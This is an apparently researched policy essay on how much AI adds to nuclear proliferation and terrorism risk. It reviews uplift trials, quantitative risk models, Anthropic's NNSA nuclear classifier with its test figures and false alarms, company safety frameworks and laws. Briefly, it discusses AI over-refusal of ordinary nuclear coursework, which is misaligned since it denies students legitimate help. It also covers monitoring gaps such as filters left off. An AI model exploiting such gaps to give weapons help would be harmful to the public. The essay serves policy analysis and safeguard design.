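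So few people finished the core steps that the trial could not have detected a moderate difference. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, a skill needed in much of biology, compared with 55% of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier, and got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

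The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got the details wrong when a task required specific materials. AI users placed their first orders for materials sooner than people without AI, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

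Forecasters had expected AI to make a bigger difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Expert opinion about nuclear uplift could be wrong by a similar margin, in either direction.

These trials tested beginners, who may not be the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that the gain may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In an Anthropic trial earlier in 2026, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 in a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even their best plans were not fully workable, and the exercise took place on paper.

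### How far do the biology results carry over?

A weapons laboratory ran the pilot with ten novices, and its researchers explain why nuclear threats differ from biological ones. Someone can grow an organism from a small sample using common equipment, so skill is one of the main barriers. Governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, which nobody can grow. An amateur who became as skilled as a trained technician would be more dangerous with microbes than with a nuclear weapon design and no uranium. Uplift in biology therefore probably overstates the nuclear risk from terrorists and lone amateurs.

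It is harder to say how much AI would help governments, because a state programme hires engineers and physicists, while most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were undergraduates. The three researchers who struggled with centrifuge drawings in Iran were probably more like the microbiologists in Anthropic's exercise, who had scientific training but in the wrong specialism. That exercise suggests a larger benefit than the novice trials do, but it ended with a written plan, whereas Iran's researchers already had drawings and had trouble getting a real machine to run.

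Biology experiments also give quick feedback. Participants in the eight-week trial could see within days whether their cells were alive, and could try again as often as they liked. Centrifuge engineers can also see when a machine fails, but each failure uses up more time and equipment. Weapon designers may get no feedback without a nuclear test. The laboratory trials are therefore a better guide to the production of fissile material than to weapon design.

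The practical craft of nuclear weapons is also less public than that of biology. Biologists publish their methods and film themselves at work, which is presumably why YouTube was so useful to both groups, whereas nuclear weapons engineers do neither. An AI model therefore has less to learn from in the nuclear case, which would reduce uplift, but a person without AI also has less to learn from, which would increase it. It is unclear which effect is larger.

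The laboratory trials also measured mainly whether people finished within a fixed time, but a determined government can keep trying for decades. AI would help such a government mostly by saving time, so the most relevant finding for a state is probably that AI users learned to grow cells six days sooner. A modest gain of this kind could be significant over a fifteen-year programme, though nobody knows whether gains in a student's first weeks continue once a team is experienced.

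Even a large uplift doesn't increase the danger in proportion. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the likelihood of a human-caused disease outbreak would double. Presumably they thought that most novices don't want to cause an outbreak, and that those who do face other obstacles. Getting fissile material is a much bigger obstacle than any in biology, so the same uplift in nuclear skills should increase the risk by less.

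### A threshold for "material" uplift

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposed a definition of "material" uplift, a term used in company safety policies, and tried it on an unnamed model before its release. Their study includes a nuclear task and is the closest thing to a published nuclear uplift trial.

Researchers recruited 527 people with limited training in the relevant science and asked them to write attack plans for an imaginary scenario. One group used only a search engine. Another had the AI model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much AI helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one.

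Experts then scored the plans without knowing which people had used AI. They rated each step on measures including accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Uplift counted as material if, for both new and revised plans, AI raised the score on at least one measure by a tenth of the scale or more and the difference was statistically significant.

| Type of weapon | Material uplift? | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction from the model |
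|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear (obtaining and moving material only) | No | 26% |

Amazon's model exceeded the threshold in a test on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. This result is a problem for the "already public" argument because the comparison group could search the same open literature. Amazon's team then retrained the model and changed its filters, and the retrained model no longer exceeded the threshold.

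The nuclear participants planned only how to get and move nuclear material, so the result does not show whether AI could help with enrichment or weapon design. It gives some support to the argument that materials are the obstacle, because the model did not substantially improve novices' plans for getting and moving them. But the participants had taken at most two courses in nuclear science, and nobody could check how realistic their plans were by carrying them out. AI might be more helpful to an insider at a nuclear site or to people with smuggling experience.

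"No material uplift" is also a weaker finding than no uplift. The rule was deliberately strict, so a model would fall below the threshold if it clearly helped people write new plans but did little for existing ones, or if it raised every score by a twentieth of the scale. That threshold may be sensible for most kinds of harm, but it is probably too high for a nuclear explosion.

The chemical result shows that the quality of a model's answers may reveal little about uplift. The experts rated the instruction as expert-level in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans, yet those plans were not materially better than plans by people with a search engine. The search engine may have been good enough for the task, or the novices may have been unable to make full use of the help. Scoring only a model's answers can't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for predicting what a more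 skilled user would gain.

A trial of AI assistance with enrichment or weapon design would need participants with engineering training and judges with classified knowledge. Governments could run one, but they would be less likely to publish more informative results.

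## How could the added risk be estimated?

Trials can measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task. To use that result to estimate the added risk, analysts also have to assume how the task combines with everything else a weapons programme needs. The two simplest assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about AI's effect on risk, even when the numbers are the same.

### Multiplying the steps

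The first way, which comes from engineering, is to list the steps that lead to a disaster, estimate the chance of each one, and combine them. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the first full-scale study of this kind covered reactor accidents and appeared in 1975. Reactor engineers can look up how often a pump fails, but analysts of nuclear terrorism have very few real cases to learn from, and governments have not agreed on a method for assessing the threat.

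The table below gives invented numbers for a hypothetical government that has to succeed at four steps to get a bomb in secret. For simplicity, success at one step does not change the chance of success at the others, so the chance of succeeding at all four is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0048, or about 1 in 200.

| Step (invented chances of success) | Without AI | AI improves knowledge | AI also shortens the work |
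|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Equipment | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Material | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Staying undetected | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| All four | 0.0048 | 0.0057 | 0.0071 |
| Increase over no AI | | 19% | 48% |

The last step becomes more likely to succeed because a shorter programme gives other countries less time to discover it. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it each year, the chance that it stays secret is about 20% over fifteen years (0.9^15) and about 25% over thirteen. In this example, the two years that AI saves add more risk than the better knowledge does. In Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, AI would probably have helped mainly by saving time, so an estimate that left out time would miss much of AI's effect.

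Because the four numbers are multiplied, raising knowledge from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the total by 19% whatever the other three are. Someone who could measure the gain in knowledge would therefore know the relative increase in risk without knowing how hard it is to get uranium. Since no chance can exceed 1, better knowledge can increase the total by at most 25% for a government that starts at 0.8, but could multiply it by up to ten for an actor that starts at 0.1.

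### If only the weakest step counts

The second way is to take the lowest of the four numbers as the chance of success, as if a programme were a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The lowest number is 0.1, for material. Raising knowledge to 0.95 or the chance of staying undetected to 0.25 doesn't change it, so on this model AI adds no risk.

The argument that materials are the obstacle depends on the weakest-link model, although the people who make it rarely say so. If the probabilities of completing each step multiply instead, AI could raise the risk by a fifth or a half even if the argument's premises are true. The National Academies report that decades of analysis have consistently identified the difficulty of getting nuclear material as one of the most effective barriers to nuclear terrorism. That finding is well supported, but it fits both models, so it can't show which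 one is right.

The weakest-link model is right in two situations. If a step is impossible, the chance of success is zero on either model and knowledge makes no difference. The model is also right about how long a project takes when its tasks run in parallel. If a plant needs ten years to make enough material and the designers need three to finish their work, an AI system that cuts the design time to two years does not get the bomb finished any sooner. North Korea's early programme, which had to wait for its reactor, was probably limited in this way.

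For the chance of success, however, the weakest-link model would be correct only if every government that managed the hardest step also managed all the others. This is partly true, since a government that can enrich uranium probably has competent engineers for other work too. Simply multiplying the chances of each step therefore makes success look too rare. But a government with material can still fail, or other countries can discover its programme and stop it, so the real chance should lie between the two models' estimates, and better knowledge should usually raise it somewhat.

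The argument also assumes that knowledge has no effect on the material step. That is reasonable for a group that has to steal its material, but not for a government that makes its own. If AI raised the chance of getting material from 0.1 to 0.12, risk would rise by 20% even under the weakest-link model. If the steps multiply, and AI also makes the other two improvements in the table, the overall probability would be about 0.0086, or 78% higher than without AI.

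### A group that can hardly get material

A terrorist group, again with invented numbers, has a 0.001 chance of getting material and a 0.1 chance of having enough knowledge. Its chances at the other two steps are the same as the government's, so its overall chance of success is 6 in a million. If AI raises its chance of having enough knowledge to 0.4, its chance of success rises to 24 in a million.

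AI has made this group four times as likely to succeed, but that added only 18 chances in a million, while the 19% gain for the government added 900 in a million. AI could accurately be said either to quadruple the danger from a terrorist group or to add almost nothing to it, so it is important to know the absolute figure as well as the relative one.

The 0.001 is a guess, and many people would choose a higher number. The best-known published example is much higher. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) assumed two capable groups, each with a 30% chance per year of trying to get a weapon or material. A group could steal it as outsiders, use an insider, buy it on a black market, or persuade a state to provide it. Averaged over the four routes, an attempt had a 20% chance of success. If it succeeded, the group had a 40% chance of turning what it had acquired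 into a working weapon, and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. With these assumptions, an attempt led to an attack about 5.6% of the time, and the chance of at least one attack in ten years was 29%.

In Bunn's example, knowledge mainly affects the 40%. If AI raised that to 50%, again an invented change, the chance of an attack within ten years would rise from 29% to about 35%. Anyone who finds Bunn's figures plausible should be much more worried about AI than someone who accepts 0.001.

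Bunn's figures now look somewhat high, since no terrorist nuclear attack has happened in the twenty years since he published them. But this is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because even with a constant yearly risk of about 3.4%, as he estimated, the chance of twenty years without an attack would have been about one in two. He did not present his figures as a forecast, and he invited readers to use their own numbers, noting that informed observers' estimates of the risk over a decade ranged from 1% to 50%. He also warned that the choice of model usually creates far more uncertainty than the choice of numbers. The difference between multiplying the steps and counting only the weakest is one example.

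Some evidence supports a lower number than Bunn's for theft. According to the National Academies, an insider committed or helped with every theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium that investigators understand well enough to explain. AI could help a group work out which sites to approach, but it can't provide a trusted employee who is willing to steal.

Even a tiny increase in the chance of an attack has a cost when the harm is large. Bunn put the damage from one attack at $4 trillion, including some of the global economic and political effects. An increase of 18 in a million therefore adds $72 million in expected damage for each group that tries, which is small compared with other dangers.

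### When AI gives wrong answers

AI can also reduce the chance of success. If the government in the table trusted bad advice and its chance of having enough knowledge fell from 0.8 to 0.7, its total would drop by about 13%, from 0.0048 to 0.0042. A false lead that delayed it by two years would also lower its chance of staying undetected.

Experts are more likely to catch a model's errors, as Anthropic's biological and chemical tests suggested, so the same model might help one programme and harm another. An average over all users would not show this difference. It would be unwise to rely on errors for protection, because models make fewer each year and a determined government can hire people to check the answers.

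### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog modelled a different part of the problem, whether states could hide their programmes from other countries. They describe a race between proliferators and detectors and give each side an index. The proliferators' index, for tools such as AI and 3D printing, starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detectors' index, for tools such as satellites, starts at 50 and jumps by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The gap is the proliferators' index minus the detectors', so it starts at −30.

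A formula turns the gap into the chance that other countries detect a secret programme:

*chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))*

The article also prints a simpler version with the opposite sign, which would make detection more likely as proliferators pulled ahead. The published results match the version above, which gives a chance of detection of about 89% when proliferators are 5 points behind, 55% when the two sides are level, and 21% when proliferators are 5 points ahead. The chance never falls below 10%, because Allison and Herzog assume there is always some chance of discovery.

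They then assume that states worldwide start secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get the expected number of undetected attempts for each of three speeds of AI progress. In another version, the rate of attempts can rise to four times its normal level because more states are tempted to try once proliferators have a clear lead.

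| AI progress | Assumed doubling time | Proliferators overtake detectors | Undetected attempts in ten years | If more states are tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 years | after about 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 25 months | after about 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Fast | 7 months | after about 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.44 |

An expected 0.17 attempts means about a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade. The chance is 33% for 0.40 expected attempts and 76% for 1.44.

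The chance of detection falls so sharply around the point where the two sides are level that the results depend almost entirely on when the proliferators overtake the other side. Practically every attempt before then is detected, while about 90% of later attempts stay hidden. At the normal rate of attempts, the expected number that go undetected is therefore roughly 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years left in the decade after the proliferators overtake. This gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, very close to the published figures.

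Allison and Herzog use the model mainly to compare policies. They find that three large, early improvements in detection would remove nearly all the risk if AI progress is slow and halve it if progress is medium. If progress is fast, the improvements barely help because proliferators still overtake detection. In that case, they conclude, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

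### Problems with the model

Allison and Herzog say that the model is a way of structuring the debate and not a prediction. This is the right way to read it, because the indices do not measure anything. The starting values of 20 and 50 reflect a general view that detectors are ahead today, but no observation could show that 20 is right and 30 is wrong. Yet starting the proliferators' index at 30 instead of 20 would raise the result for slow progress from 0.17 to about 0.27, and starting it at 10 would lower the result to about 0.01.

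The starting point also makes a secret programme implausibly easy to find. With a gap of −30, the programme has about one chance in 180,000 of escaping detection, yet Iraq hid the scale of its project until 1991. The slope of the formula is meant to reflect the IAEA's aim of detecting around 90% of significant diversions of material, but the formula gives 90% only when the gap is about −5.

The growth rates have a similar problem. Allison and Herzog base slow progress on the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery, though satellite imagery surely helps detectors more. They base medium progress on the long-standing trend in computer chips and the 25 months between two of OpenAI's models, and fast progress on a trend in which some general AI abilities double every seven months. None of these measures progress in weapons work. An AI system may become twice as good at writing software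 without becoming nearly twice as useful to a centrifuge engineer, because tacit knowledge and verification are hard to supply. General progress is still better evidence than none, and assuming that AI would stop improving would have been badly wrong. In the slow scenario, models level off at about the standard of a capable graduate student, which AI has already passed in mathematics.

The rate of attempts has the best support, but it is based on states that have little to gain from AI's knowledge. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technologically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, or about 0.05 programmes a year in total. These states already know how to produce fissile material. The ten do not include countries with money but few experts, which could gain much more. As a check, Allison and Herzog count the secret programmes that other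 countries have uncovered since 1991, leaving out two that began earlier, and get 0.06 a year. The true rate may be higher, because this count includes only programmes that were found.

In the model, detection can only improve. But inspectors' access depends on politics as well as technology, and they can lose it quickly, as they lost most of it in Iran in 2025 without any advance in AI.

The most striking result, 1.44, is also the least certain, because it depends on how many more states would try if they thought they could hide their efforts. Allison and Herzog say they chose those numbers for plausibility because there is no precedent. They are probably right that the number of states trying matters, though. The four-step example covers a government that has already decided to try, and AI could also increase the total risk by leading more governments to begin.

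The model also doesn't estimate how many attempts would produce a bomb. An undetected attempt can fail for the other reasons that programmes fail, so 0.40 undetected attempts would mean fewer than 0.40 new nuclear states. The model has no scenario without AI, so its closest measure of marginal risk is the difference between fast and slow progress, which is 0.23 undetected attempts per decade, or 1.27 if more states are tempted.

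### What data would replace the assumptions?

SaferAI, a research group that works on AI risk management, has a more systematic method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It starts by estimating each step of an attack without AI, using past cases. Experts then estimate how that would change if an AI system could do a particular test task but nothing harder. They answer separately, discuss their answers, and revise them. Each gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. A computer draws thousands of values from these ranges and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible results instead of a single number.

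Murray and colleagues developed the method for cyberattacks, where there is far more data. As a small check on whether experts were paying attention, they secretly changed three of the twelve estimates they sent to one cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), had nine experts estimate the effect of AI in one scenario and used language models as additional estimators. Few people know both AI and nuclear weapons well enough to make such estimates for a weapons programme, and a language model's estimate of its own usefulness to one would be hard to trust.

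Splitting a risk into more steps does not always improve the estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that a small step is easier to judge, but that experts may each imagine a different way of doing the step, so the combined figure describes no real case. They also warn that a detailed list will leave out some routes. This is a serious problem when estimating nuclear risk, because nuclear programmes have changed methods and suppliers when they were stuck.

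Even so, better data could replace several of Allison and Herzog's assumptions:

- **Detection.** Historians could compare when each known programme started with when other countries learned of it. For Iran's enrichment programme, the public found out after about fifteen years. Intelligence agencies often knew earlier than the public, so the best version of this data is secret.
- **Attempts.** Opened archives could show how many governments seriously considered a bomb, including those that gave up before anyone noticed, and whether a lack of experts was the reason.
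- **AI's effect on the work.** Researchers could give teams of engineers a harmless task that resembles the one Iran's three researchers faced, such as getting an unfamiliar industrial machine to run from incomplete drawings. Repeating the trial with each new generation of AI models would give a growth rate for a relevant skill.
- **Material.** Records of thefts, smuggling and security failures could narrow the range for groups that cannot make their own.

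The last of these matters even to someone interested only in AI. Suppose the trials established that AI raises the government's knowledge from 0.8 to 0.95, but nobody knew whether the government's chance of getting material was 0.01 or 0.3. The relative increase in risk would be 19% either way, but the absolute increase could be anything from 0.00009 to 0.0027. Further testing of AI models would not narrow this thirtyfold range.

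## If the facts are public, is there any point in restricting AI answers?

Companies have to decide what their models will answer before anyone knows how much nuclear risk AI adds. Most people who ask about nuclear technology are students, engineers, journalists or simply curious, and refusing to answer deprives them of information. A restriction is worthwhile if it removes enough risk to justify that loss, which depends largely on what the company restricts.

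### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented measure is the classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA announced in August 2025. Anthropic built it from an NNSA list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with Anthropic. The classifier labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email.

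The NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had users' privacy to protect, so Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones for testing the classifier. There were more than 300, some harmful and some harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA repeatedly checked the results, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier each time. In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described as harmless conversations wrongly flagged. Axios later corrected the story.

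The test produced no false alarms, but it included too few harmless prompts to rule out an error rate that would matter in real use. The three percentages are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time. In real use, harmful conversations are presumably a tiny minority. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, 100,000 conversations would produce about 95 correct flags and 1,000 false ones.

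The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A later step, in which software summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

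The test figures are also weak evidence about harmful requests that nobody anticipated, because Anthropic generated the prompts from the NNSA's examples. They don't show whether a classifier runs on every conversation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on some traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Finally, the figures measure how well the program sorts conversations but not how much risk it removes, because a user whose conversation it labels correctly might have found the same answer in a library or had no prospect of getting uranium.

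### Where companies rank nuclear risk

OpenAI's original safety framework, from late 2023, tracked nuclear threats in the same category as chemical, biological and radiological ones. In April 2025 OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risk a "Research Category", meaning an area that could cause severe harm but doesn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A nuclear explosion is severe and irreversible, so OpenAI's doubts were presumably about whether AI's contribution is plausible, novel or measurable.

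OpenAI still ranks nuclear risk below biological and chemical risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet legal requirements, says the company builds its safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats. It gives three reasons: a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of knowledge, some of it classified; builders face physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment; and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The framework puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading, but OpenAI wrote the upper risk tiers around biological and chemical threats.

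Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. The policy gives "weapons development" as one example of a field where automated research could upset the balance of power, but the tests for its automated research threshold focus on AI research.

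According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company prioritises harms that are both severe and likely, and where AI plays a clear role beyond what other technologies already make possible. It gives less weight to kinds of attack that have been rare in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Nuclear terrorism fits this lower-priority category, since no terrorist group has ever carried out a nuclear attack. Secret state programmes fit it less well, because governments have started them repeatedly.

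Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, is the only one of the three current policies that treats all four kinds of weapon alike.

| Company | How it ranks nuclear weapons | Baseline for its weapons thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No nuclear threshold | AI models of 2023 (new chemical and biological weapons) |
| OpenAI | Below biological and chemical | Tools available in 2021 (biological and chemical weapons) |
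| Google | In one category with the other three | No generative AI |

These baselines stay fixed as models improve, so a new model isn't judged safe by comparison with its predecessor. But companies can still consider rivals' models when deciding whether to release their own. Google allows its reviewers to consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected. Anthropic allows a similar argument, though its board and an independent trust must approve the report if the argument plays a major role in the decision. This is the "already public" argument applied to other chatbots instead of libraries, and it gets easier to make each time a company releases a capable model.

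The low ranking is reasonable for novices, whom OpenAI's middle tier covers, because they have little chance of getting fissile material. It is harder to justify for a government with money but few experts, and none of the three companies has a threshold written for such a government's nuclear programme. The companies are also inconsistent about uncertainty. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out, and if nobody can study nuclear risk properly without classified information, an AI company can't rule out nuclear danger either.

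### What governments require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a nuclear weapon, but excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. California's legislators therefore accepted the "already public" argument for facts but not for expert help.

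The law has brought nuclear risk back into company documents. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for nuclear threats, but the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53 covers them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for companies to assess the risk from nuclear weapons, as Anthropic noted when it supported the code. Under both SB 53 and the code, the company decides what its model should refuse.

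The federal government's main contribution has been the NNSA's expertise. President Trump's order in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology may have ended the company's access to that expertise. Anthropic wants a federal law, but it argued in its June 2026 proposal that Congress should override state laws only with rules at least as strong as those in the proposal.

Experts outside government have begun to organise as well. More than 100 of them met at Asilomar in California in April 2026, and the organisers then adopted the non-binding *Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) call for a standing forum in which AI companies and outside security experts decide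 together which capabilities need limits. They note that companies may be the first to notice a new capability but need weapons specialists to judge whether it is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and protections.

### The case against restrictions

Restricting AI answers does little to keep public facts from users. If a model refuses to explain what enrichment is, the user can look it up in an encyclopaedia. The case for restricting help with using facts is stronger, because novices with AI did much better on biology tasks than novices who had only the internet.

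Restrictions also burden honest users. Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse ordinary nuclear engineering coursework. People who look for secret weapons programmes also combine open sources about nuclear sites, as the IAEA did in North Korea, and a model that refused to help with this would make their work harder.

The most serious objection is that anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. Google warns that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, may allow people to remove its safeguards. It also says its recommended protections against the theft of weights will be effective only if the whole industry adopts them. If only a few companies' models refused to help, that would stop lone amateurs, who are the least likely to get uranium, more easily than governments with computers and technical staff, which AI could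 help most.

This objection is weaker if the free models are less capable than the restricted ones, because a government using the free models would get worse help, or the same help later. Delay has mattered in the past. Pakistan hurried to buy equipment before export rules tightened, and the 1994 freeze left North Korea for eight years with only the plutonium its reactor had already produced.

Some critics think the effort would do more good in guarding nuclear material, and the Frontier Model Forum leans toward that view. For the invented terrorist group whose chance of success AI raises from 6 to 24 in a million, better guards that halve its chance of getting material would reduce 24 to 12. Refusals that deny the group AI's help half the time would reduce it to 15 on average. Guarding material does slightly more in this example, but doing both would reduce the chance to 7.5. The two measures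 also use mostly different resources, since an AI company's engineers can't guard a uranium store. The main one they share is the time of government weapons specialists.

### The case for restrictions

Refusing to help design a weapon hinders almost no legitimate work, because hardly anyone outside a government laboratory has a lawful need for that help. Refusing to help with enrichment might do more good, since help working out why a machine is failing might have saved Iran's researchers years. But it would also hinder engineers at civilian plants, who have legitimate reasons to ask the same questions.

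Vetting users can reduce this conflict. In 2024, Anthropic described a plan to assess how trustworthy a partner is and how beneficial its purpose is before relaxing any protections, and its current policy includes exemptions for trusted users. There are few civilian enrichment companies, and governments license them, so checking that someone works for one should be easier than checking that someone is a biology researcher. Vetting would help students less, but they seldom need practical help with centrifuges.

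Another argument is that misuse of a chatbot leaves a trace. The company can see a series of questions over several weeks, while a library has little idea what its readers are working on. The nuclear classifier was announced as a monitoring tool that flags conversations, which could be useful even if the user learns nothing new. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes an Anthropic report on real cases of misuse in biology involving scientific researchers. A similar warning about a nuclear programme would be valuable, since other countries discovered several programmes years after they began.

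Monitoring requires companies to inspect the conversations of many innocent people to find a few suspicious ones, and it misses governments that run open-weight models themselves. Refusals can also push suspicious users towards those models, so a company that wants to learn about a programme may do better to watch an account for a while than to block it at once, provided the answers in the meantime contain nothing useful.

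The strongest reason to act now is that models are improving faster than institutions can prepare. The NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, and the classifier appeared sixteen months later. A company that waited for proof of danger to start this work would have a capable model in public use for more than a year without the protection. OpenAI treats a single capability test as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later get more out of the same model. These are reasons to build the protections early, though not necessarily to apply them strictly from the start.

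### Restricting facts and restricting help

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of restriction as one. An AI company can restrict facts, for example by refusing to explain how enrichment works in general. It can also restrict help with a particular project, such as selecting and combining sources, diagnosing a machine, or checking a design.

The evidence is against restricting published facts. Refusing to repeat them removes little risk, because people can already use a search engine, and it affects every student who asks. Companies could go further and remove some information from their models' training data, but the Frontier Model Forum says it is an open question how well this works. A capable model might also work out some of what the company removed.

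The evidence moderately favours restricting tailored help with weapons. Programmes in Pakistan, Iran and Iraq spent much of their time getting things to work, and in the biology trials AI mainly helped people find and combine information. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for biological and chemical weapons. Its lowest tier includes a model that gathers public information within a field. The next tier includes a model whose help is like talking to a specialist, is hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and lets the user solve problems.

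Some requests fall between the two kinds. A student and a weapons engineer might ask for the same reading list. Asking whether a published claim is correct sounds like a factual question, but it can also be a request for verification. US officials with access to secrets are not allowed to answer that question. A model's answer is worth less than theirs would be because the model has not seen the secret data, but it becomes more valuable as the model gets better at physics. A single question often isn't enough to tell which kind of user is asking, but several conversations together might be, as they were with the false alarms about the Middle East.

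The best policy on present evidence is to answer general questions freely, refuse tailored help with weapon design to everyone, and keep detailed help with enrichment for vetted users. The benefit is probably small, since these restrictions can't cover open-weight models and most terrorists lack nuclear material, but the drawbacks are probably small too if companies apply the restrictions narrowly. If free models become as good as the restricted ones at this kind of work, refusals will lose most of their value, and governments will have to rely on guarding material and finding secret plants.
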